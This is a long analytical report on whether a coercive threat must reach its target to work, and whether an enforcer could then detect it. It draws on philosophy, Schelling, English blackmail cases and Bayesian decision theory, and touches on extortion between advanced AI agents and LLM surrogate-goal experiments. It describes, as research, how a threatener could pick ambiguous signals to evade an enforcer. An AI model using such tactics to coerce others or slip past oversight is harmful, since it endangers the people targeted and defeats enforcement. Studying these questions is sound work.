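# Must a coercive threat be known to its target, and does that help an enforcer detect it?

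## What is the argument, and why would an enforcer want it to be true?

A coercive threat is a conditional prospect of harm that one agent creates to make another comply, as when a gang tells a shopkeeper to pay or lose the shop. Philosophers, game theorists and lawyers have long studied such threats, and a small recent literature covers threats between advanced AI systems. One question is whether an enforcer, a body charged with suppressing threats, could find them. A threat changes what someone does only if that person learns of it or works it out, so a successful threat can't be completely secret. This seems to imply that anyone who knew what the victim knows could find the threat too.

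In this report, the threatener is the agent that will harm another, or seems ready to, unless it gets what it wants. The target is the agent whose choice the threatener is trying to change. The enforcer is a body with the task and power to stop prohibited threats.

Tobias Baumann, who writes on risks of very large amounts of future suffering, gives a small example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice owns a button, and by pressing it she can wipe out everything Bob has, though she loses $500 herself if she does. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. The possible endings are these:

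| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Let *p* be Bob's credence that Alice will press the button if he refuses, meaning how probable he thinks this is, from 0 to 1. Suppose he also trusts her to leave him alone if he pays. Refusing leaves him with (1 − *p*) × $10,000 on average and paying leaves him with $9,000, so paying is better whenever *p* is above 0.1. Alice's real intentions affect his choice only through *p*. If *p* is 0.2, he will pay even if the button is fake, and if *p* is 0.05, he will refuse even if Alice fully intends to press it.

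Bob has some reason to doubt Alice, because once he has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gains her nothing. She can solve this with a conditional commitment, a binding disposition to press the button if he does not pay. The threat is then worth making whenever the chance that Bob gives in is above one third, since she gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't. Most of the waste comes from execution, which means carrying out the threatened harm after a refusal. When the chance is exactly one third, Alice's expected profit is zero, but the button goes off two times in three and destroys $10,500 of the pair's money, an expected loss of $7,000 between them.

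### Why some writers want threats prevented

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that legal prosecution may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann writes that its illegality is plausibly the most important deterrent, then asks what would deter extortion in a world with powerful AI, where present law might have little effect.

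*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that such threats could target people directly, for instance with private information uncovered by AI surveillance, or target AI systems that act for people, for instance with hacking that reduces a system's resources. If skill at attack grows faster than skill at defence, coercion could require fewer resources, become more widespread and perhaps be harder to detect. An agent that can make binding commitments can use them to make threats or to commit itself never to give in to threats.

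Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a more everyday case in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his decisions, and a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob may leave. If he stays, the rival may spend the money and achieve nothing except harm to him. The paper tests a way to deflect the threat. Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that he does not share. The agent is told to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, and Bob is unharmed if it does. Across 101 scenarios, the experimenters checked whether language models reacted to both kinds of threat alike. In the method with the fewest side effects, the model first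 decides whether a scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal and, if so, translates it into the ordinary threat and responds to that.

Deflection does not prevent the extortion itself. The rival still has a chance of driving Bob out of the market, and Baumann concedes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) that deflection does not stop a target from losing resources or a malicious agent from using them to grow stronger. Preventing that would take something more like a ban.

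The stakes are highest in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on whether the long-term future will go nearly as well as it could. They put much of their hope in trade between groups with different values. Suppose most people would be content with a recognisable utopia, while a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each would get almost everything it wanted.

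Threats could undo this. If Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, she can commit to mistreating large numbers of them unless he hands over resources, which she then uses for things he thinks worthless. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed. A footnote to the essay illustrates the danger with a case in which executed threats take up 1% of all resources. If bad things weigh as much as good ones, even the worst threats lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the 1% outweighs the remaining 99%, and the future as a whole is worse than nothing. People with the right values may also be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of what they own to extortion even if no one ever carries out a threat.

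The 1% is an illustration, and nobody has estimated the real figure. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not looked into threats in much depth and that there is little public writing on them, partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge of the subject makes threats more likely. Still, on any view that gives bad outcomes extra weight, threats would not have to be common to do great damage. In his summary of Forethought's essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that threats might be quite hard to prevent.

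Moorhouse and MacAskill do not think it is obvious that a legal system which reliably prevented threats that could destroy value would be stable and agreeable to all parties. Most legal systems already treat threats of violence as crimes, punish extortion and blackmail, and recognise duress, where someone enters a contract unwillingly or with no reasonable alternative. But no legal system has yet drawn a line that excludes every threat that could destroy value, and in a footnote they take this as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw. In another footnote they mention one difficult case, threats to withhold a large benefit, against which the law today offers far fewer remedies than it does against threats to cause harm.

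That doubt is about what a ban should cover. Policing a ban is a separate difficulty, which mostly affects whether it would be "stable". Getting agreement may be the easier part, because extortion destroys more than it transfers. Baumann also notes that an agent that cannot tell whether it will be the threatener or the target in future conflicts has reason to want threats in general to be harder to make. The agreement is harder to keep if each party suspects the others of extorting in secret.

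In the original example, the fine needed to deter Alice depends on how often the enforcer detects threats. Suppose she is certain that Bob will pay, so the threat is worth $1,000 to her, and that she keeps the money even if she is caught. An enforcer that catches half of all threats can deter her with a fine of a little over $2,000. An enforcer that catches one in ten needs a fine of more than the $10,000 she started with, and if the rate drops much further, she won't own enough for any fine to deter her. *Research priorities for preventing threats* also raises the more ambitious possibility of checking whether an agent is being extorted before its money can move, which would require a correct and timely judgment in each individual case.

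### The detection argument

An enforcer in this position would like some assurance that the threats can be found. The detection argument offers that assurance in four steps.

1. A threat coerces only through the target's beliefs.
2. Those beliefs rest on information that the target has.
3. An enforcer with the same information and equal reasoning ability would reach the same beliefs.
4. So every threat that coerces is detectable by such an enforcer.

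Step 1 contains the knowledge condition, the claim that a threat coerces only if the target learns of it or infers it. Suppose Alice builds her button, binds herself to press it unless $1,000 arrives by Friday, and tells nobody. Bob has no idea about the threat and sends nothing, and on Friday his money disappears. Alice has harmed him badly but has not coerced him, because nothing he did that week was a response to her. Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis of coercion includes a similar requirement.

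The "information" in step 2 has to be read broadly. Bob's credence that Alice will press the button may come from a message she sent, a glimpse of the button, or what she did to somebody else last year. An enforcer that has a copy of the message but knows nothing of Alice's history does not have the same information as Bob.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which treats forming a belief as a kind of calculation in which the same evidence and the same competence give the same result. If Bob reaches a credence of 0.2 from the evidence, the enforcer does too, and can see that Bob has reason to pay and that Alice has given him that reason. If step 3 is right, step 4 follows.

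The conclusion covers only threats that the target knows about. It does not cover the secret button in the Friday example, or harm that an agent inflicts on others who never knew what it wanted from them. This gap may matter little for extortion, because Alice has no use for a threat that Bob has not heard of. Such a threat cannot bring in $1,000 and may cost her $500. The same reasoning does apply to a threat that Bob hears and defies, even before Alice presses the button, because he knows about it.

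If the argument is sound, the enforcer can concentrate on what reaches the likely targets. Otherwise, the enforcer might have to search every agent capable of doing harm for hidden conditional commitments. For AI systems, that would mean working out from their code or training how they would behave in situations that have not yet come up. Hiding the threat from Bob would not help Alice either, because the threat can work only if he knows about it.

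All this concerns whether a threat is detectable in principle, meaning that an enforcer would recognise it if it had certain information and reasoned well. A real enforcer, with the records and staff it has, may not reach that conclusion. Suppose Alice whispers her demand to Bob in the street and he pays an hour later. The threat was detectable in principle, since anyone who knew what Bob knew would have recognised it. But the enforcer has only a bank record of $1,000 passing from Bob to Alice, which could be rent.

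The argument can fail at three points between the target's knowledge of a threat and the enforcer's detection of it: access to the information, the inference drawn from it, and the target's willingness to disclose it.

In the case of the whisper, the enforcer lacks access to the target's information. Step 3 assumes the enforcer has this information, but the argument doesn't show how the enforcer would get it. This is especially a problem when the threatener uses a private channel, a means of communication whose content the enforcer cannot read.

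An enforcer can read every word of an exchange and still struggle to infer whether it contains a threat. Alice may say only that it would be a pity if something happened to Bob's savings, and two competent readers may differ over what she meant. They may also agree on what she will do but disagree about whether it amounts to a threat. Baumann defines extortion as threatening to make another agent worse off than it would have been by default, unless it hands something over, and admits that this "default" is a vague notion. On a strict reading, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is also extortion if a pure egoist would have walked past. In his 2018 essay, Baumann calls telling threats apart from mutually beneficial trade "quite difficult", and suggests that teaching machine-learning systems to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem for preventing the worst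 outcomes from AI.

Disclosure matters because the easiest way for the enforcer to learn what Bob knows is for Bob to tell them. But he may not want to, because he still has $9,000 to lose, Alice still has the button, and she may also have demanded his silence.

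## Must the target know of a threat for it to coerce?

The detection argument starts from the claim that a threat coerces only through the target's beliefs. Most philosophers who discuss that claim begin with Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", in which he tried to state exactly when one agent, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some act A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* lists his conditions in slightly simplified form, and all of them must hold. In the table, P is Alice from the button example, Q is Bob, and A is his keeping the $1,000 she wants.

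| Nozick's condition | In Alice's case | What must be true of the target |
|---|---|---|
| P aims to keep Q from choosing A | Alice wants Bob not to keep the $1,000 | Nothing |
| P communicates a claim to Q | She tells him about the button | He has received the message (communication) |
| The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about something that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing A | If he keeps the money, she will press it | He would rather lose $1,000 than everything |
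| The claim is credible to Q | Bob thinks she may well press it | He believes it, at least in part (credibility) |
| Q does not do A | Bob sends the money | He complies |
| Part of Q's reason is to make the consequence less likely | He sends it partly so that she won't press | He complies partly to avoid the harm (motive) |

The communication, credibility and motive conditions all fail if Bob has never heard of the button. The list is slightly stricter than the knowledge condition because it requires a message, whereas a target who works out the threat alone also meets the knowledge condition.

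*Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, reconstructs how Nozick came to require that the target recognise the threat. He started from a list of conditions by the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, which required the threatener to intend the target to recognise the threat but did not require the target to recognise it. Suppose a man shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot. His hearer notices a loose rock hanging overhead, takes the shout for a friendly warning and stands still. The man has made a threat and his words have got him what he wanted, but the hearer was only trying to avoid the rock. Nozick therefore added that the target must know that the threatener has threatened it.

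The handout argues that the addition is unnecessary. On J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, a speaker succeeds in threatening someone, as in warning someone or opening a meeting, only if the audience takes the words in roughly the right way. If that is correct, recognition was already part of the meaning of "threatens". The dispute is about where to put the requirement, and on either view an unrecognised threat coerces nobody.

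A target's knowledge of a threat is not enough to make the threat coercive. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maximilian Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake but hands over the money out of pity for the robber. On most accounts, the robber did not coerce the victim, even though the victim heard the demand and paid.

### Belief without truth

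Nozick used two cases to distinguish coercion from a lack of freedom. In one, a man does not know that he would be caught and punished if he robbed a certain bank. Nozick considers him unfree to rob it but not coerced into leaving it alone, because the punishment played no part in his thinking. In the other, a victim gives in to a bluffer who has no means of carrying out the threat. The victim was coerced despite being free to refuse.

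So coercion depends on whether the target believes the threat, not on whether it is true. Bob may pay even if Alice's button is fake. This helps the detection argument, because an enforcer that looked only for agents with the means to do harm would miss a bluffer, while one that knew what the target had heard and believed would have a much better chance of detecting the threat.

It may still matter whether the threatener wants the victim to give in. The handout describes someone who shouts the same words as a joke, with no intention of doing anything, and a hearer who takes them seriously and freezes. Its author is unsure what to call this, since it sounds odd to say that the hearer was coerced when nobody was coercing him. A bluffer, unlike the joker, wants the victim to give in. The joke and the bluff may seem identical to the hearer, so an enforcer that knew only what the hearer believed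 could not tell them apart.

### Accounts that start with the coercer

Nozick's list departed from an older use of the word "coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mainstream view from Aquinas to the 1960s was that coercion included both the use of force and threats of force, and the philosopher J. R. Lucas called imprisonment its paradigm form. Nozick left out the use of force and made coercion depend on the target's psychology and on whether the target gives in.

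Scott Anderson favors a view closer to the older one. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he objects that Nozick requires very little of the threatener, who need only make a threat with certain aims and beliefs. A man with a gun and a child with a water pistol can both do that. Under Nozick's conditions, they differ only in whether the target takes them seriously. Anderson thinks this omits the main explanation, which is that the man can coerce because of what guns do to people and because he has gone to the trouble of getting one. On Anderson's account, coercion is the use of a power to enforce one's decisions about what someone else will do, whether through force and violence or through threats of them.

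Others object only to the requirement that the target give in. According to the encyclopedia, most writers appear to side with Nozick, though Carr (1988) dissents. Grant Lamond, who also counts direct force as coercion, focuses on the threatener's deliberate attempt to apply pressure, whether or not it works. There is a good reason to agree with Carr and Lamond. A robber may threaten two people with the same gun, and one pays while the other, who happens to be in a foul mood, refuses. It seems strange to classify the robber's conduct differently in the two cases. The majority can reply that when the target refuses there is no coerced act, so there is no need to ask whether the target was responsible for it, which was one of the main reasons for wanting a definition.

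Neither side of that dispute drops the requirement that the target know of the threat. A shopkeeper who refuses the gang has still heard its threat. If we call the gang's conduct coercive anyway, we no longer require compliance, but we still require communication. Lamond's approach could perhaps extend to a threat that was sent but never received, since the sender has tried to apply pressure. But such a threat has not changed what the target does, and it is more natural to call it a failed attempt to coerce.

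Unlike a threat, force can work on people who know nothing about it. Kiener separates physical coercion, in which someone is acted upon, from volitional coercion, in which the victim has to act. If a guard locks a cell while the prisoner sleeps, the prisoner is confined even if he never tries the door. If this counts as coercion, then some coercion doesn't require the target to know about it.

The knowledge condition, though, applies only to threats, and Anderson's account leaves it in place for them. He writes that someone who coerces with a weapon generally has to acquire it, carry it, make its existence known and be ready for the obvious countermeasures. Even a bluffer with an imitation gun relies on what his victim already knows about real guns and the people who have used them. But Anderson also counts force as coercion, so a ban that used his definition would cover an agent that simply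 seized or disabled another's property. Nothing in the detection argument suggests that the victim would have information revealing this in advance.

Nozick raised a more awkward case. Suppose earlier coercion has put some act so far out of reach that the target no longer thinks about it. Nozick left unsettled whether the threatener has coerced the target into not doing it. For example, a gang may have beaten a trader years ago for selling on its street, and he now plans his route without thinking of that street. He did learn of the threat once, so the knowledge condition holds as a claim about his history. But there may be no recent message, and no present belief that he could report. Anderson's account fits this case better, because it can treat a standing threat such as the criminal law as coercive even where nobody can say which particular acts it has altered. An enforcer relying on the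 target's information would have to look far into his past to find evidence of the threat.

### Targets who cannot be reached

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) treated the target's knowledge as a practical matter. He points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat and the commitment behind it must both be communicated, so a person who cannot receive messages may escape being threatened. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. A kidnapper can expect no ransom if he cannot contact the family, and Schelling suggests, conceding that it may be impractical, a law that would immediately confine all the victim's friends and relatives so that no one could receive the demand. Employers who rotate their watchmen, or assign them in random pairs, protect them from threats as well as bribes. A business that hands its debts to a collection agency no longer hears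 any threats the debtors might make.

The target also has to learn what the threatener wants. Schelling describes a witness whom the authorities hold in custody, where nobody can reach him to tell him what to say. The witness may guess that something bad will happen if he gives the wrong testimony, but without instructions he cannot give the right one, so the threatener gains nothing from the threat.

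Becoming reachable by a threat can leave a person worse off. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo, the Duke's deputy, holds a prisoner whom he intends to kill and has no reason to torture. The prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life. Angelo proposes a dishonourable bargain, she declines, and he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. She would have been better off staying away because, as Schelling observes, the torture was worthless to Angelo until there was somebody he could profitably threaten with it.

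The button example leads to the same conclusion, though these are illustrations and not data. Let *r* be the chance that Alice's message reaches Bob, and *q* the chance that he pays if he reads it. If she has bound herself to press the button whenever the money doesn't arrive, the threat is worth making only if *rq*, the overall chance that he pays, is above one third. If *q* is one half, *r* must be above two thirds. Bob can therefore protect himself by changing his address and ignoring letters from strangers, if this lowers *r* to, say, 0.4.

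Leaving his post unopened protects Bob only if Alice finds out in time. If she still believes that *r* is 1, she will commit herself and send the letter. The chance that he pays is then 0.2, so she presses the button and he loses his savings four times in five. If he had opened his post, he would have lost them one time in two. Schelling likewise says that it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives if the sender is already committed to the threat. This is why he advises soldiers facing a riot to look impassive, catch no one's eye and act as if they could not tell one rioter from another. The crowd has to see that its threats are not getting through, or someone may make one and then feel obliged to carry it out.

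A target can also receive a threat without understanding it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recalls British and American diplomats in the early 1950s trying to explain to Mohammad Mossadegh, then prime minister of Iran, what would happen to his country if he stayed obstinate in its dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. It was apparently uncertain whether he understood them. Schelling concludes that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear or understand it.

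### Punishing a threat before it arrives

A legal ban on threats can apply before the target learns of the threat. On 1 July 1969, Eugene Treacy posted a letter from the Isle of Wight, in England, to a woman in Frankfurt whom the law report calls Mrs X. He demanded £175 by 10 July and threatened to send her husband photographs of her with someone named Kane if she didn't pay. She received the letter, a friend told the police in England, and they arrested Treacy when he came to collect his mail in London. A court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for blackmail, which the Theft Act 1968 defines as making an "unwarranted demand with menaces" in order to gain something or cause a loss.

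English criminal law generally covers only what people do in England. Treacy argued in his defence that he had made his demand in Germany, because nobody makes a demand until the other person receives it, and his letter was received there. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected his appeal by three to two in *Regina v. Treacy* (1970), better known as *Treacy v DPP* (1971). The majority held that he had made the demand in England, when he wrote and posted the letter.

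Lord Diplock, one of the three, thought that a man in ordinary conversation would say "I have made a demand" as soon as he had posted the letter, and might add later that it had got lost. Diplock also gave a separate ground, that the Act applied if either the blackmailer's acts or their harmful effects took place in England. The Court of Appeal had already gone further than the case required. It said, "To make a demand is not the same thing as to make it known," and thought that a blackmailer makes a demand even if the victim is too deaf to hear it or cannot read, so long as he has addressed it to somebody.

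The two dissenters took a view much closer to Nozick's. Lord Reid imagined a blackmailer who telephones to say "Pay up or I shall kill your brother John", but gets a wrong number and is heard by a stranger who has no brother John. Reid considered this only an attempt to make a demand. Lord Morris pointed out that no menaces had yet disturbed Mrs X on the day Treacy posted his letter.

Because her letter did arrive, what the judges said about lost letters went beyond the facts of her case, but later courts have followed it. In the Court of Appeal case *Pogmore, R. v* (2017), a balloon pilot had emailed demands from Nepal to the directors of an English company that had ended his contract. The judges described blackmail as a "conduct" offence, which means the prosecution must prove what the blackmailer did but not any effect on the victim. They accepted that a person can make a demand without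 communicating it, and they read a 1993 statute as allowing English courts to try demands sent into the country from abroad.

So in England a threat can be a complete crime before it has coerced anyone, and even on Reid's view the sender of a lost letter has attempted a crime. This is sensible if the aim is to deter threateners, since the sender behaves just as badly whether or not the letter arrives. But it means that the ban also covers threats the target never learns of, for which an enforcer lacks the evidence that the target's knowledge would provide. The police caught Treacy because Mrs X read the letter and told someone. If it had gone astray, he would have been just as guilty, but she would have had nothing to report.

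### Harm from threats that never coerced

If the letter had been lost, Treacy would have waited until 10 July, taken the silence for a refusal and perhaps sent the photographs to the husband. Mrs X would then have suffered the full harm without a chance to prevent it by paying.

This is execution without coercion, like the secret button that wipes out Bob's money on Friday, and the knowledge condition does not cover it. But here nobody meant to keep the threat secret. A threatener can easily be wrong about whether its message arrived. Schelling notes that if the threatener wrongly thinks the target can receive the threat, the threatener may have to carry it out, which leaves both worse off.

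Alice could avoid the mistake by committing to press the button only if Bob has acknowledged her letter, but she has a good reason not to: Bob could then defeat every threat by never acknowledging anything. If she instead commits to press it whenever the money doesn't arrive, Bob can't escape that way, but she will also press it when her letter is lost. The threateners that are hardest to evade are therefore also the most likely to harm targets who don't know about the threat.

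Schelling describes a safeguard that is missing when the target never receives the threat. After a target has heard a threat and defied it, but before the threat is carried out, both sides would like to undo the commitment, since carrying it out no longer serves any purpose. They may not manage it, but both know there is something to undo. A target that is unaware of the threat cannot ask for mercy or offer a compromise, and it has no reason to call the enforcer.

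The threatener may also gain from carrying out a threat that the target never received. According to Schelling, one way to make a threat believable is to stake one's reputation on fulfilling it, with later negotiations in mind. A gang that burns down a shop whose owner never got its note has frightened every other shopkeeper on the street. Those shopkeepers know about the gang, and an enforcer with their information could detect the threats against them, but only after the first shop had burned.

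The sources don't estimate how often a demand would fail to reach its target, and among agents with reliable communication this might be rare. These failures still matter because much of the case for preventing threats rests on the harm done when they are carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration of that harm does not distinguish victims who refused a demand from victims who never heard it. If the target never heard the demand, an enforcer could know everything the target knows and still find no sign of the threat. It would have to intercept the message or discover the threatener's commitment, a search that the detection argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

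## If the enforcer has the target's information, does it follow that it can detect the threat?

Suppose Alice's threat has reached Bob and the enforcer has the same evidence he does, namely the letter, the glimpse of the button, and the stories about what she did to somebody else. According to step 3 of the detection argument, the enforcer will then reach the same beliefs as Bob. Whether that amounts to detecting the threat depends on which beliefs make Bob pay and how much evidence those beliefs require.

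Let *h* be the size of the harm and *c* the cost of complying. As before, *p* is the target's credence that the harm will follow if it refuses. Let *q* be its credence that the harm will follow even if it complies. Refusing costs *ph* on average and complying costs *c* + *qh*, so a self-interested target complies when

(*p* − *q*)*h* > *c*.

In the button example, with *h* at $10,000, *c* at $1,000 and *q* at 0, this gives Bob's familiar threshold of 0.1. (The formula treats the harm as equally large in both cases. Strictly, Bob has only $9,000 left to lose after paying, but this makes no difference when *q* is 0.)

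Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, called thresholds of this kind "critical risks." *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) defined the Soviet Union's critical risk as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking first and waiting. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), he applied the idea to coercion. The coercer has to make the risk that the target perceives exceed the target's critical risk, either by raising the first or lowering the second. He thought North Vietnam had a much higher critical risk than the Soviet Union had in the Cuban missile crisis and perceived a much lower actual risk, and that the United States could do little to change either.

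A threat can fail because *q* is too high. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), puts the historical success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on whose count is used. Pauly argues that credible and severe threats fail when the target expects to suffer whatever it does. In the 1990s, for example, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with weapons inspectors or sanctions without them. In such a case *p* and *q* are both close to 1, so the left side of the inequality is close to zero, and even a terrible harm gives the target little or no reason to comply.

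Pauly also describes a dilemma for the coercer. Making a threat more credible tends to undermine the target's assurance that complying will keep him safe. Suppose a display of ruthlessness raises Bob's *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 but also raises his *q* from 0 to 0.45. He would have paid before the display, but now he won't. An enforcer that looks only for signs that Alice is dangerous would think the second situation was more coercive. To judge whether she can coerce Bob, it needs to know both of his credences.

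### How much evidence a coerced target must have

Very few strangers would destroy Bob's savings over $1,000, so suppose he starts with a credence of 0.001 that Alice would. Evidence has to raise that to 0.1, which means raising the odds from 1:999 to 1:9. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bob needs a ratio of 999/9, or 111, so he must have seen something at least 111 times as likely if Alice would press the button as if she wouldn't.

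The detection argument is strongest in a case like Bob's, because a vague unease would not have been enough to make him pay. Something in his information is strong evidence of the threat, and it should be equally strong evidence for an enforcer that has the same information. There is also reason to expect such evidence. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, which makes threats implausible from the start. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem (or be) irrational. Each works only if the victim notices it, so each leaves evidence in the victim's information.

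However, the trace may be scattered across several clues, none of them striking alone. Three independent clues, each 4.8 times as likely if Alice would press the button as if she would not, together give a likelihood ratio of about 111. An enforcer with only two of them reaches a credence of about 2%, well below the level at which Bob pays. The enforcer therefore needs nearly all of Bob's information, since a large part of it may not be enough.

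How much evidence Bob needs also depends on how much Alice demands. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann considers a demand for $10, backed by the same button. Bob's threshold falls to 0.001, his starting credence, so he may pay on almost no evidence. Baumann measures a target's vulnerability as the ratio of what it loses by giving in to how much more it would lose if the threatener carried out the threat. In the notation above, this is *c*/(*h* − *c*), which is Bob's threshold expressed as odds. Multiplying it by 999 gives the likelihood ratio he needs. For $1,000 the ratio is 111, and for $9,000, which Baumann calls an unreasonable demand, it is 8,991.

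A threatener might try to exploit this by making many small demands, each needing little evidence. If Alice has bound herself to press her button whenever a target refuses, she gains $10 from each payment and loses $500 on each refusal, so she would profit only if more than 98% of her targets paid. Small demands are therefore a concern mainly when the threatener loses almost nothing by carrying out the threat.

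### Blackwell's theorem

A theorem in statistics gives some support to Step 3. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. He called a source an experiment and defined it by the probability of each possible observation in each possible state of the world. One source is a "garbling" of another if somebody could produce it by adding noise to the other's observations, without observing the world again. For example, a smudged photocopy is a garbling of the original letter.

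According to the theorem, one source is at least as good as another for every decision and every set of starting beliefs exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, gives a third equivalent condition, that any strategy someone could follow using the worse source is also available with the better one. In 1951 Blackwell proved the full equivalence only for cases with two possible states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a more general proof that built on work by the statisticians Sherman and Stein.

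The question of whether there is a threat has only two states, threat and no threat. With two states, according to the 1953 paper, the comparison comes down to two kinds of error, which here are false alarms and missed threats. If the enforcer observes everything Bob observes, and perhaps more, then Bob's information is a garbling of the enforcer's, where the "noise" is the loss of whatever Bob did not see. So for any rule Bob could use to recognise threats, the enforcer has a rule that raises no more false alarms and misses no more threats. This half is easy to prove, because the enforcer can ignore its extra information and copy Bob's rule.

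The harder half of the theorem is that if Bob's information is not a garbling of the enforcer's, there is some decision he can make better than the enforcer, however much data the enforcer has. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that the amount of information is not all that counts, because only some of it is relevant to a given decision. For example, an enforcer might have a record of every payment in the country and still know less about Alice's whisper than Bob does.

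The guarantee also assumes a decision-maker who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studied reasoners who consistently distort the conclusions Bayes' rule would give. Among the rules he considered, only Bayes' rule ensures that better information never hurts and sometimes helps. Someone who overreacts to evidence can be worse off than if they had none.

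Excessive caution causes a subtler problem, and one of Whitmeyer's numerical examples fits an enforcer well. Suppose stepping in is worth 20 if there is a threat and −30 if there isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The enforcer should then step in when the probability of a threat is above 60%. Its estimate starts at 50% and always moves only half as far as the evidence warrants.

- With a simple source, the correct probability is 0 one time in three and 75% otherwise. At 75% the cautious enforcer believes 62.5%, rightly steps in, and earns 5 on average over all cases.
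- A more detailed source splits the 75% cases equally into cases at 62.5% and cases at 87.5%. For the first group the enforcer now believes only 56.25% and wrongly does nothing. Its average falls to about 4.6.

A perfect reasoner would earn 5 from either source. The cautious enforcer has better information and does worse with it.

Blackwell's comparison also takes the probabilities of the observations as given, but Alice may change them. If she learns which signs the enforcer is looking for, she can choose ways of frightening Bob that honest people also use, and the evidence may no longer have a ratio of 111. Bob would also become harder to frighten, unless he knows something about her that the enforcer doesn't.

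### Enough to coerce, too little to convict

Even under ideal conditions, the theorem guarantees only that the enforcer can do as well as someone with Bob's information, which may not be enough to detect the threat. Bob pays at a credence just above 0.1, when he still thinks there is almost a 90% chance that Alice would leave him alone.

This matters most when Alice has said nothing. Neither owning a button nor wanting $1,000 is extortion, so the enforcer has to prove that Alice intends to press the button if Bob doesn't pay and to leave it alone if he does. Suppose it must be 95% sure before it punishes her. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, explains that a court could arrive at that figure by regarding a wrongful conviction as exactly nineteen times as regrettable as a wrongful acquittal. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of guilt.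 Bob's evidence has brought the odds to 1 to 9, so the enforcer needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 9, or 171.

The size of this gap depends on the demand. The figures below all assume the same button and a starting credence of 0.001.

| Alice's demand | Credence above which Bob pays | Likelihood ratio that takes him there | Further ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.001 | 1 | 18,981 |
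| $100 | 0.01 | about 10 | 1,881 |
| $1,000 | 0.1 | 111 | 171 |
| $9,000 | 0.9 | 8,991 | about 2 |

The greater the threatened harm is relative to the demand, the less the target's knowledge helps an enforcer. When the harm is far greater than the demand, a sensible target gives in on slight evidence, but an enforcer can't prove anything with the same evidence. The target needs nearly as much evidence as the enforcer only when the demand is exorbitant.

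*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, explains that an informative signal, one that changes what someone believes, can still be worthless for a particular decision if it never changes what they do. Bob's evidence is very valuable to him because it leads him to pay. But a court that convicts only at 95% would acquit Alice with or without it.

The 95% threshold is a convention that many lawyers would reject. According to *Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors*, attempts to make the criminal standard of proof more precise have had little success, and one underlying dispute is whether the strength of evidence can be quantified at all. If the enforcer needed only to think a threat more likely than not, as in most civil cases, the further ratio would fall from 171 to 9. American lawyers often put the "reasonable suspicion" that justifies a brief police stop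 at between 10% and 50%, and Bob's threshold is at the bottom of that range. So the enforcer might have grounds to investigate Alice at about the point where Bob gives in, but not to punish her.

The enforcer may never get more evidence. The best test of Alice's intention would be to see what she does when somebody refuses, but Bob's payment prevents that test. An enforcer who already has all of Bob's information also learns nothing new about Alice from the payment, only that Bob found the evidence frightening enough to pay.

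A stated threat is different because the enforcer can prove that it was made without settling whether it would have been carried out. English law makes the demand itself the crime (Treacy). Suppose Alice writes that she will press the button unless she has $1,000 by Friday. Bob may put the chance that she means it at only 20%, while the enforcer, with the signed letter, is 99% sure that she wrote it. The target's information may then contain better proof of the offence than of the danger, provided that the wording is clear enough and the enforcer can show who sent it.

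### Bob's beliefs and values as part of his information

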